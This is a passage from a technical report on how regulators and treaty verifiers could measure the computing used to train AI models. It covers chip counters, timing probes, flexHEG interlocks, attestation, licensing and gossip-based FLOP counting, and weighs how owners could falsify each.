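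They suggest several other comparisons. The regulator could estimate the hours of chip use from the energy consumed in training, which developers already have to document. It could ask cloud companies what a customer rented, but this gives only an upper limit on the chip use of a training run, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. It could also estimate the computing used from the finished model's performance, because models trained with more computing usually predict text better. This method needs no data from the developer, but improved training techniques keep lowering the computing needed for a given performance. It would be more useful for exposing a gross understatement than for deciding a case near the threshold.

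In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which makes detailed records hard to collect. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers submit averages instead of logs for each chip. This is practical when the company is cooperative, but a suspicious verifier can check very little from an average.

### What the machines record

A verifier who wants better evidence than the developer's own calculations needs measurements from the machines. Petrie and Aarne list five sources of such measurements on or next to the chip.

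| Source | What it shows | Who controls it | How the owner could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Operations performed, memory accesses, traffic on the chip's links | The manufacturer's firmware; the owner's software reads them | Reset, suppress or forge the readings from the host computer |
| Logs of programs sent to the chip | Which calculations the chip received, and in what order | The host computer | Edit the log or leave programs out |
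| Memory | The model's parameters and intermediate results | The owner, unless a separate device can read it | Tamper with the components that carry the reading |
| Network traffic | How many chips work together, and how closely | The owner's network cards and switches | Use an unmonitored link, or add meaningless traffic |
| Power | How hard the chip is working, roughly | Sensors on the board or in the building | Modify the sensor, or run extra work to blur the pattern |

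Hardware counters come closest to what a usage report needs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100 already counts floating-point operations and instructions and tracks memory accesses and power. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and programs can access them through the firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) reports that someone with full control of the host can forge the readings, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

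Program logs contain more detail but quickly become large. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator receives ten programs a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. For the 20,000 chips in the example, that is 200 megabytes a second, or about 1.6 petabytes over 90 days. The log also records only the host's instructions, so the verifier still has to trust that the chip followed them.

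Power readings are harder to falsify, because the owner has to alter something physical, but they show less about what the chips are doing. A climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead a verifier to mistake other work for training. Power readings are more useful for checking the other sources. For example, an owner who lowers the counter reading from 64% to 40% has to explain why the chips drew so much electricity.

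### Telling training from inference

A cluster's total compute doesn't show how much was used for training. An owner could truthfully report 10^26 FLOP and claim that 80% of it was inference. To check that claim, the verifier has to identify the type of work from evidence such as steady high power draw and heavy traffic between thousands of chips.

Software can recognise AI training fairly well when nobody is trying to fool it. Ansari cites research by Lennart Heim and colleagues in which classifiers recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using data from a computing cluster at MIT. The signals included power, network use and how busy the processor cores were. The classifiers were distinguishing training from other computing in general, so the result does not show that they could distinguish it from large-scale inference.

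A classifier that identifies training runs with 95% accuracy can still produce many false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company handles 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It will correctly flag 19 training runs, but it will also flag 49 of the other 980 jobs, so 49 of the 68 flagged jobs will be false alarms.

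A prover that adapts is a more serious problem. If the prover can run the classifier, it can keep changing a forbidden job until the job passes. The changes may slow training, but Petrie and Aarne think a determined party might accept the loss. Keeping the classifier secret would help against a cheater who fears exposure. But a secret is difficult to keep from a state, and treaty partners may insist on knowing how the classifier works. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing the logs and running improved classifiers on them later, which could catch a cheater who passed at first. This would work only if the logs were accurate when stored.

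Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, yet rates versions that could withstand it as "near-term", which looks optimistic. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference even when the owner is honest, because much of the training run consists of inference to generate the model's own training data.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

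Monfared and colleagues asked whether an outsider could learn anything about a chip's use without trusting the chip or its host. In their method, the verifier sends the chip a task and times the answer, which should come late if the chip is busy with something else. They built four such probes.

- **Hash puzzle.** The chip tries many inputs until one produces a suitably small hash, a short code calculated from the input. Luck plays a large part, so the verifier needs many rounds to see a trend.
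- **Sequential delay.** The chip squares a very large number over and over, and can't start a step before finishing the previous one. The timing is much steadier than for the puzzle.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The chip multiplies huge tables of numbers, here with 32,768 rows and columns. This occupies its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI work.
- **Memory residency.** The verifier fills part of the chip's memory with random data and later checks, without warning, whether the data is still there.

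They tried the first two on an Nvidia T4, a much smaller GPU than those in frontier clusters, while language models ran on the same chip. The puzzle took longer when a small model occupying 2 GB of memory was running than when the chip was otherwise idle, and longer still when the model occupied 9 GB. On an H100, larger models also slowed the matrix multiplication more than smaller ones did.

The memory probe gave the clearest result. The researchers placed 60 GB of random data on an H100 and asked for a hash that depended on both the data and a fresh random number. If the data had moved to the host's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, a delay that is easy to detect even over a network. When they loaded a model with 72 billion parameters, it did not fit beside the test data, so some of the data spilled into the host's memory. The researchers could detect this from the delay.

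In ten-minute trials, the three probes that run continuously noticeably increased power use, and the puzzle and the sequential delay also slowed the language models. The memory probe used almost no extra power because it ran only at random moments, about a minute apart on average, but it took up most of the chip's memory. It therefore seems better suited to showing that a chip is not running a large model, for instance during an agreed pause, than to measuring a working cluster.

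None of the probes produces a FLOP total or shows whether the competing work is training. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for suspicion and did not measure how often the probes would be wrong. The probes can detect small rounding differences between GPU models, but they cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model, such as two H100s. This is a large gap for a usage report, because an owner could use a spare, undeclared H100 to answer the challenges while the declared one trains.

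### Meters inside the chip

A meter that the owner can't alter would avoid most of these problems. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and rated each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip metering received the third rating, "requires R&D", which means it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including this one, are also the least mature. The ratings are based on published work rather than hardware tests.

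Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would reuse the existing performance counters, which might be enough for domestic regulation of cooperative companies but is the weakest option against a hostile owner. The second would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would stop part of the chip when its computing allowance ran out. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would amount to about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The third, which Ansari prefers for international verification, would put a single separate processor in a protected enclosure with the accelerator.

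Ansari cites an earlier estimate that developing the feature would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. The timing matters because requiring the feature is easiest while only a few companies make advanced chips, and that may not last.

### The flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne give a detailed description of the separate processor, in a design they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. It can then issue a signed certificate without revealing the model or the data. A tamper-evident enclosure surrounds both the guarantee processor and the accelerator.

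In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path as an "interlock". All data and instructions for the accelerator pass through it, so the owner can't send the chip a job that bypasses the processor. It encrypts what leaves the enclosure, and because it controls the keys, it can identify which other chips can read the data and therefore belong to the same cluster. It can also repeat a small sample of the accelerator's calculations. To repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. The verifier then has to trust only this simpler processor and can treat the accelerator as a black box. Given an operation count for each chip, the processors could also keep a shared total for a whole training run.

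The two sides still have to trust the guarantee processor itself. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design so that either side could pick finished chips at random and compare scans of them with it. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result.

Choosing where to put the interlock involves a compromise between security and speed of deployment. The easiest part to replace is the network card, which links a server to the rest of the cluster. But an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with nearby chips over its direct links, and only about 128 gigabytes a second over the route that leads to the network card, so an interlock there would miss most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. It could also try to read the accelerator's memory, but a skilled attacker might falsify those readings. An interlock closer to the chip would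 see the missed traffic but would require much faster hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic would take computing equal to about 0.5% of an H100's capacity for the network route, 3% for the direct links and 11% for the connection between the chip and its memory.

The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and ideally nobody should open it for repairs. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip. However, it would hold more accelerators, so a failure inside would be more likely, and an attacker who got through would gain access to all of them.

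Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres then planned. That looks ambitious given their estimates. Manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all leading accelerators, and older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, the older chips would stop being useful for frontier work between late 2028 and early 2033. Fitting the parts to existing accelerators could take two to four years if integration went smoothly, after a research effort costing $10 million to $100 million. Changing only software or firmware would be faster, but would rely on the limited protection in current chips.

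Petrie and Aarne report only one piece of flexHEG hardware, a prototype that measures power at high resolution. It measures from outside the accelerator, so it avoids the difficult work of building an interlock. A year later, in April 2026, Ansari still rated the full design as needing research and development.

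## What can be concluded from a report that is untrusted or out of date?

Even a perfect meter inside a chip has to send its readings through the owner's servers and network, where the owner could change, delay or drop them. Digital signatures let a verifier detect changed readings, but delays and omissions need other remedies. Without those remedies, the verifier has to work out what it can still infer from the last report that arrived.

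### How a device signs a report

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. On current servers it usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE). RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this as an isolated part of a computer that protects code and data even if the operating system is compromised. A usage report could work the same way, with a meter reading added to the statement:

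1. During manufacture, the chip gets a pair of keys. The private key stays in protected hardware and makes signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to one of its genuine chips.
3. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, and combines the results into a "measurement".
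4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a challenge or nonce.
5. The chip signs a record that contains the meter reading, the measurement, its firmware version and the challenge.
6. The verifier follows the certificates from the chip's key back to the manufacturer's published root certificate. It then checks the signature and compares the challenge and the measurement with the values it expects.

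Real devices use several keys, and a permanent secret in the chip certifies the ones that sign reports. That secret and the hardware around it are the root of trust, because every signature from the device depends on them. According to *Attestable Audits* (2025), which applies attestation to safety tests of AI models, nobody is supposed to be able to extract the signing key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that the verifier should receive the public key before the chip takes any measurements. This prevents an owner from later presenting a key it made itself.

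Current chips can already sign the measurement of their software. The trustworthy FLOP meter is the missing part, since Ansari found no working prototype.

### What a valid signature shows

If a report's signature is valid, it doesn't matter who carried the report. The owner, a cloud company or even a rival can store it and pass it on, because the verifier will detect any change. The verifier therefore doesn't need its own connection to the data centre.

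A valid signature doesn't make a reading true, as the example of the reset counter showed. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of decisions made by AI systems. Abak notes that anyone who controls a valid key can sign a well-formed false report and omit other reports. AIREP therefore grades records by whether they are internally consistent, whether an accepted key signed them, and whether an independent witness has confirmed the latest one. Even the highest grade doesn't establish that the recorded event took place.

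The software measurement has gaps too. A hash means little until someone has examined the software behind it, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains. Publishing every release in a public log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected it, but it prevents an operator from secretly installing a malicious version. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed the danger of settings that the measurement leaves out. If such a setting could turn off a usage meter, the measurement would be the same whether the meter was on or off.

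The measurement also describes the software at start-up, so it will not show whether someone later compromised the operating system and changed what runs. An attestation often covers only one virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and run unmonitored work there. Gloria Z calculates that if such work used 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs of 10^15 FLOP/s each, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months. That is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On the 20,000 chips of the example cluster, it would take under two months.

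Researchers with physical access to commercial secure hardware have broken its attestation, and the owner of a data centre has physical access to every machine in it. Someone who obtained a chip's private key could sign any reading without the chip. So a valid signature shows only that the chip or someone who has its key signed the report.

How much this matters depends on who might be cheating. Each chip has its own key, so a large fraud needs many keys. Suppose the example owner ran at 64% utilisation for 90 days and wants to report 40%. It would have to forge the readings of at least about 7,500 chips, even if the forged readings showed no work. A company that fears exposure might not risk forging that many. Petrie and Aarne think that reports from TEEs may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a big effort to attack the hardware would be difficult to hide. For verification between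 states, they would add tamper-evident casings, separate sensors and national intelligence. In April 2025 they noted that Nvidia did not claim its TEEs were secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

Flaws that an attacker can exploit through software may be worse, because one attack could work on every chip of the same model. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with new firmware, but the verifier then has to stop trusting reports from machines that still run the old version, including machines whose owners were merely slow to update.

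An unsigned report is weaker evidence but still has some value. If an owner admits to passing a legal threshold, a regulator can usually believe it, although a company might exaggerate to impress investors. A denial proves little, but it commits the owner to a figure that later evidence can contradict.

### What a stale report still proves

A stale report (one that is genuine but old) proves less the faster the facts in it can change. The total amount of computing done is the easiest case, because it can't fall and the chips' top speed limits how fast it can rise.

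Suppose a counter of operations only ever rises, and it read C at time t0. At a later time t, the true total lies between two limits:

C ≤ total at time t ≤ C + peak rate × (t − t0)

The total is at the lower limit if the chips have been idle since t0, and at the upper limit if they have run at full speed. The example cluster has a peak rate of 20,000 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. One week without reports therefore leaves up to

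2 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

unknown. This is more than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier with a week-old report can't rule out that the owner has since trained an entire notifiable model.

That is a worst case. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range for training language models, the cluster would do 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a week and need almost ten days to reach the EU threshold. But Baker and colleagues put the highest utilisation for some workloads at around 90%, so a cautious verifier would use the peak figure.

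The same stale report can show that the chips have not yet passed a higher threshold. Suppose the counter started at zero on 1 July and read 6.2 × 10^25 after 90 days. Even at full speed, these chips would need about 22 more days to reach 10^26, so until then the verifier needs no new report to know that they have not passed it.

The next reading shows how much work the chips did during the gap. If the counter has risen by 4.8 × 10^24 in a week, the chips averaged 40% of their peak, even if every daily report in between is missing. The verifier still doesn't know what the work was or when it happened. The chips may have run steadily all week, or at full speed for 2.8 days and then not at all.

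These conclusions hold only if nobody can reset the counter, the list of chips is complete and the peak rate is correct. If the chips can run twice as fast by switching to 8-bit numbers, the unknown amount for one week doubles to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An owner might also run chips faster than their rated speed. Baker and colleagues note that a chip designer whom the verifier distrusts could publish false specifications. They suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or taking some apart and scanning them to see how much they can do per clock cycle.

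Other claims in a usage report have no speed limit as convenient as this one.

| Claim in a report of 1 July | What it still proves in August | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The chips had done at least this much | Up to peak rate × elapsed time more |
| Chip identity | A chip with this key existed | Someone may have broken, scrapped or replaced it |
| Location | The chip was there on 1 July | It may be in any country that a plane can reach |
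| User | This customer was renting it then | The operator can switch customers in minutes |
| Type of work | The chip had started this software | It may have run anything since |

An old report of where chips were or who was using them is useful mainly as history. It can show who had the chips when a particular model was trained, or where an investigator should start looking for missing ones.

More frequent reports reduce the amount of computation left unaccounted for. In the example cluster, daily readings leave up to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP unaccounted for, and hourly readings leave up to 7.2 × 10^22. To keep the amount under 10^24, the verifier needs a reading about every 14 hours. The messages are tiny, so the main burden is keeping the chips reachable.

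### Replayed reports

The random challenge prevents an owner from replaying July's report in October, because the old report can't contain a number that the verifier chose later.

A challenge also shows when the report was signed, because the chip must have signed it after the verifier sent the number and before the answer came back. If the exchange takes a second, the reading is practically current. The chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock for this, so the owner has one less part to tamper with.

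Challenges at random times rely on a connection to the outside, but developers increasingly want to protect their models by cutting the machines off from the internet (air-gapping). Baker and colleagues note that the two may be incompatible. An inspector could carry the challenge in and the answer out by hand. If the round trip took two days, the example cluster could do up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the meantime. That may be acceptable for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but less so for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

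### Withheld reports

A challenge doesn't help when the owner withholds a report. The simplest precaution is for the chip to number its reports, so that a verifier who receives 41 and 43 knows that 42 exists. The chip can also include the hash of each report in the next one, so that changing, removing or inserting a report breaks the link to the one that follows.

Neither method can detect records missing from the end of the chain. If the owner hands over reports 1 to 40 and withholds 41 to 45, the chain still looks complete to the verifier. AIREP handles this with an outside witness, who signs a statement giving the chain's latest number, its hash, its length and the time. The verifier can then tell whether any records up to that point have been cut off. The witness has to be independent, and Abak doesn't accept a different key as proof of independence, since one person can hold several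 keys. Finding a witness whom both sides accept may be harder than the cryptography. The witness also can't vouch for records they were never shown.

Baker and colleagues instead propose that the chip securely store a count of the certificates (signed records of its workloads) that it has issued or is still preparing. The verifier sends a challenge, and the chip returns the signed count. If the chip has issued 90 certificates and the owner has handed over 88, two are missing. The verifier can't tell from the count what the missing certificates contain, but can demand them by number.

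The chip needs permanent storage that can only count upwards, such as tiny fuses that it burns one at a time, with enough capacity that it never runs out. A cheaper version keeps the certificates in ordinary memory and requires proof that the power has stayed on. To check this, the verifier could give the chip a password when it starts and ask for it back later. But every power cut would then erase the evidence, even in an honest data centre.

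A certificate count is complete only if the chip never ran without the reporting software. An owner who restarts the chip with other firmware could run a job that produces no certificate, and the count would stay at 90. Baker and colleagues suggest exposing this with another counter for the clock cycles during which the chip runs firmware without an approved signature. Manufacturers could also remove the option to switch off signature checks at start-up, but their attempts to do this on other devices have left flaws that people could exploit.

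Some chips may also never report at all. To address this selective reporting, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for establishing which devices took part in a training run. Chips could record the identities of other chips they were connected to, though passing records between machines creates further problems.

### Reports that contradict each other

Counters make some contradictions easy to recognise. If a later reading is lower than an earlier one, or exceeds it by more than the chips could have computed in that time, at least one reading is wrong. Two readings from the example cluster taken a day apart can't differ by 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because its daily maximum is 1.7 × 10^24. Two different reports with the same number and valid signatures from the same chip would be more serious, because either the device is faulty or someone else has its key.

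The contradiction alone doesn't show which report is false. It would be a mistake to take the newer one, or the one that arrived first, because a cheater can control the order in which reports arrive. AIREP deals with this by keeping the uncertainty on record. Its checking software gives each comparison one of five results:

- satisfied
- failed
- missing, when the evidence isn't there
- not evaluated, when something needed for the check is invalid or unclear
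- indeterminate, when the evidence doesn't decide the question

If two records give incompatible outcomes and nothing shows which came first, the result is indeterminate. AIREP also distinguishes an instruction from its execution, so for accelerators, a server's log that it sent a job would not count as evidence that the chip ran it.

Sorting evidence this way takes little computation, but it leaves many unresolved cases for people to investigate. Abak designed the format for individual AI decisions and calls it experimental. The September 2026 test version includes checking programs in two programming languages, but nobody has shown that independently written software for creating and checking records works together on the same version. Applying the format to accelerator use would take further design work.

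### Licences that lapse without a report

A verifier can use all these methods to detect that something is missing, but only offline licensing, a separate method, forces the owner to supply it. The chip holds a digital licence for a certain amount of work, and a meter deducts work from this allowance as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

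To prevent forgery, the issuer signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that the owner can't change. The licence names one device, so the owner can't use it on several. Each new licence also has a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects old numbers, so the owner can't reuse a licence. Intel already sells a similar scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers pay to unlock processor features.

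For usage reports, the issuer would grant the next licence only after receiving the last report. Baker and colleagues describe a version of this, as do Petrie and Aarne. The most work that could be unknown to a verifier would then be the amount left on the licence, rather than an amount that grows with time.

If each chip in the example cluster gets a licence for 5 × 10^19 FLOP, all 20,000 together can do at most 10^24 FLOP, even if they go a year without reporting. At 40% utilisation each licence lasts about 35 hours, so the issuer has to send out nearly 14,000 a day. A licence that lasts a week would be easier to administer but would allow 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP between reports. A meter that counts clock cycles would be easier to protect than one that counts operations, according to earlier work cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. But it would limit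 running time rather than operations, so the verifier would again have to assume that the chips ran at their peak rate.

The larger problem is political. Whoever issues the licences can shut down the cluster, and a state is unlikely to let a rival do that to its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few known chips belonging to the owner could approve the licences while the verifier watches all communication with them. This sounds easier to agree on, but the verifier would see every approval without being able to refuse one, so the owner could keep licensing its own chips after a violation.

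### When an honest machine goes offline

If one chip in a thousand misses its daily report for an innocent reason, the example cluster will produce 20 missing reports every day. With a rising counter, the verifier can usually wait, because the machine's next reading will show how much it did while it wasn't reporting. A chip that was switched off will show no increase. Similarly, the certificate count shows how many certificates are missing. If the owner must instead answer within seconds, the verifier can't tell a broken network cable from a refusal.

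A chip that never comes back is harder to verify, because nobody can read its counter. A single missing chip hardly matters, since it can do at most 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. But an owner who claimed that 1,300 chips had failed on the first day of that period could secretly use them to do 10^25 FLOP. The verifier could ask to see the failed chips, or require the owner to hand them in before installing replacements.

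A lost connection is most disruptive under a licensing scheme. If the connection to the issuer fails for longer than a licence lasts, chips stop working even if their owners have followed the rules. Even a few expired licences could hold up an entire training run. The issuer could allow a reserve licence for emergencies, but this would double the amount of work that can go unreported.

### Logs that stay with the owner

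Detailed logs contain trade secrets and sometimes customers' data, so an owner may not want to hand them over every day. The owner can instead keep each log and send the verifier only its hash. If there is an incident later, the verifier asks for the log and recalculates the hash. A match shows that the log existed in its current form when the verifier received the hash. Without the earlier hash, the owner could have written the log just before handing it over.

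If the owner deletes a log, the hash shows that something is missing but can't restore the log. It also can't show that the log was accurate to begin with. An agreement would have to specify how long owners must keep their logs and what happens if they lose them.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing records of inference would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. They worry about privacy, because prompts can contain medical records or state secrets. They suggest encrypting the data and keeping it in the customer's own country, exempting customers with small amounts of data, or letting large customers store their own. The verifier could also choose a random sample from the hashes, without seeing the contents, and the owner would keep only the records in the sample. While the owner is still producing the records, it mustn't learn which ones the verifier has chosen,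 or it could behave properly for those and cheat on the rest.

They also suggest deleting data within days if nothing looks wrong. This conflicts with their idea of storing programs securely until better methods of checking them exist. If programs were stored, a cheater who can fool this year's tests could still be caught by tests developed over the next five years, which might deter a long-running violation. Perhaps an agreement could provide for keeping training code and data for years and deleting users' prompts quickly. Training records can be large, though. The program log alone came to about 1.6 petabytes for the example cluster over 90 days.

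Someone who steals a chip's key in 2028 can use it to sign a new log dated 2026. AIREP therefore lowers the grade of every record signed with a key that the verifier has since revoked, whatever date the signer wrote on it. A hash that the verifier received in 2026 would show that the matching log existed by then, because a thief can't change a hash the verifier already holds.

### What working systems have shown

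Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already use attestation in commercial AI services designed to keep prompts private even from the company running them. Before sending a prompt, the user's device checks the receiving server's attestation. Gloria Z hopes that auditors could build on the same checks, but sees the second virtual machine as the main weakness in that plan. Checking that one server is running the right software is enough for a user, but a verifier of usage needs to know about all the work on all the chips.

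Two other companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have worked on ways to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's approach, the processors use built-in keys to sign a list of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which is used to sign any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check that the training ran as claimed. When Petrie and Aarne described it in April 2025, Nvidia's secure mode worked only within a single server, so no large training run could use it.

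Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology for AI chips, comes closest to selling attested usage reports. It issues "AI Passports" based on signed hashes of a model's weights, the code that runs safety checks, the software environment and its settings, as *Confidential Computing & TEEs* explains. Customers can download the evidence and check it against the certificates of AMD, Intel or Nvidia without relying on Lucid. According to Lucid's *Independent Attestation Verification*, a passport shows which software was present when the chip signed but not whether that software is still running, so Lucid advises customers to repeat the check regularly. The document also explains that Lucid supplies the list of expected hashes, so a customer who wants to know what the software does still has to trust Lucid or examine the code.

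Passports contain no FLOP total. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test that part in a government-funded research institute, on two servers with eight H100s each. A replaceable management card in each server will sign power readings, and a separate device in the cluster will compare these and other signals with a signed list of declared jobs. The device will then issue a receipt linked by hash to the previous one. The institute will try to defeat the system using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad.

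This is an 18-month plan with targets but no results so far. Lucid says that the system isn't good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it up to 100,000 accelerators. Its 16 chips would need about 20 years at full speed to reach the EU threshold. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. That would easily distinguish 40% utilisation from 64% in the example cluster, but a 10% error in the cluster's 90-day total is still 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

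## Can usage records spread between machines without a central collector?

Most of the methods described so far send every record to one place, such as a verifier's office or a monitoring device in the cluster. That collector can break down, and under a treaty both sides would have to accept it. Giving every chip a full copy of the records would take too much space. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of all the programs run would grow by 1 GB a second in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. With a million accelerators it would grow by 10 GB a second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

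A FLOP total takes up far less space. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way for accelerators to compute one together by attaching their counts to the data they already exchange.

### How the count works

The method uses flexHEG hardware, in which an interlock handles all data entering and leaving an accelerator. It has four steps:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again. No earlier results remain on the chip.
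2. The interlock creates a new session identity for its accelerator and sets the FLOP counter for that session to zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every source that could have influenced the data, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving interlock reads the incoming log and adds any sources that are missing from its own. If a source appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

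Between messages, each interlock raises only the entry for its own accelerator. If L is the count for a source in the receiver's log and R is the count in the incoming log, the rule in step 4 is

new L = max(L, R),

and the total is the sum of all the entries.

Take two accelerators, A and B. The numbers in the first three rows are Petrie and Aarne's own.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
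| Both start | A: 0 | B: 0 |
| A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 FLOP and sends the result back | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A does 500 more and sends the new result to B | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 |
| A delayed copy of A's first message reaches B | No change | No change |

When B's result comes back to A, each log correctly totals 3,000 FLOP. If the chips kept only a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting A's first 2,000 operations twice.

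The delayed message lists A at 2,000. B already has 2,500 for A and keeps the higher figure, so the old record has no effect, no matter how many times it arrives.

All of this assumes that each interlock has a correct count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock could get this count from performance counters, program logs or power readings, but none of these is yet secure against a hostile owner.

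### Version vectors and grow-only counters

Computer scientists first used this kind of record to keep track of files. *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (Parker, Popek and colleagues, 1983) described a method for LOCUS, a network operating system at the University of California, Los Angeles. LOCUS kept copies of a file at several sites, and users could keep editing their copies when the network split. Each copy carried a version vector, such as ⟨A:9, B:7, C:22, D:3⟩, which counted the edits made at each site.

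When the connection returned, the software compared the vectors. If one vector was at least as high as the other in every entry, its copy was up to date and could replace the other. But if users had edited one copy at site C and another at site D during the split, each vector was higher in one entry, and the copies were in conflict because each contained an edit that the other lacked. Someone then had to reconcile the two files, and the new vector took the higher value for each site. The FLOP log also merges vectors by taking the higher value for each entry, but there a conflict is harmless, because it only means that each of two chips has done work that the other has not yet received a record of.

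In *Comments on "Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems"*, Ramarao (1987) objected that nobody can maintain version vectors if a network can rearrange itself arbitrarily after a split. This may not affect the FLOP count, since counting FLOPs doesn't require deciding whether two copies of a file conflict.

The most similar data structure is the grow-only counter. *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) suggests using it to count clicks on a web page that many computers host. Each computer raises only its own entry, a rule that *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) calls the single writer principle. Computers merge their records by taking the maximum for each entry, and the sum of the entries is the number of clicks.

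Shapiro and colleagues also explain why a single shared number doesn't work. Suppose two computers start at zero and each counts one click. If they merge by taking the higher number, they get one click instead of two. If they merge by adding, a repeated message counts the same click again. With a separate entry for each computer, reordered or repeated messages don't change the result. Messages can also go missing, as long as the newer counts eventually arrive.

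This guarantee assumes that the participating computers are known in advance, no counter overflows, and no computer behaves maliciously. The FLOP log relaxes the first assumption by adding new sources as they appear. The second is safe because Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes for each count, which a chip doing 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 2.5 million years to fill.

The third assumption is the weak one. An attacker who controls an interlock can underreport its accelerator's count, and no other machine has a higher figure to correct it. The attacker could also inflate another accelerator's count. Every log that received the false figure would keep it until the real count exceeded it, because no message can lower an entry.

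Encryption between devices helps, but in Petrie and Aarne's protocol each device uses the same key for everyone it sends data to. An attacker who breaks into one device could therefore forge messages from all the devices that send data to it. To limit this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device occasionally sign a hash of its past transmissions with its private key, which it doesn't share. The devices also need to know which public keys belong to genuine chips, so the method still depends on a list from outside the cluster.

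### How fast gossip spreads

FLOP logs travel only with working data. If a verifier wanted counts to reach machines that don't otherwise communicate, the machines could use a gossip protocol, in which each regularly contacts another and passes on its records. The classic description is *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989), from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. It uses terms from the study of disease, calling a site that lacks an update "susceptible" and one that passes it on "infective".

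In a simple model of how fast an update spreads, every machine that has the update sends it to one randomly chosen machine each round. The number of machines that have it roughly doubles each round at first, then grows more slowly as more messages go to machines that already have it. In a cluster of 20,000 machines, about half have the update after 14 rounds, and the last ones get it around round 25. A cluster of a million needs only nine or ten more rounds.

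At one round per second, a count would reach the whole example cluster in about 25 seconds. Even at full speed, the chips could do only 5 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, which is negligible beside a threshold of 10^25. Network traffic is a bigger worry than this delay. The Xerox researchers found that choosing partners uniformly at random loaded the network heavily. In their simulations of Xerox's own network, favouring nearby machines spread updates almost as quickly with less traffic.

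### Which questions an old entry can answer

Suppose B's log lists A at 2,000 FLOP when A has reached 2,500. If A has sent nothing since it reached 2,000, the extra 500 operations can't have influenced the data on B. The old entry therefore still correctly records how much of A's computing could have contributed to the model on B. If A later sends the result of those operations, the new count arrives before the result does.

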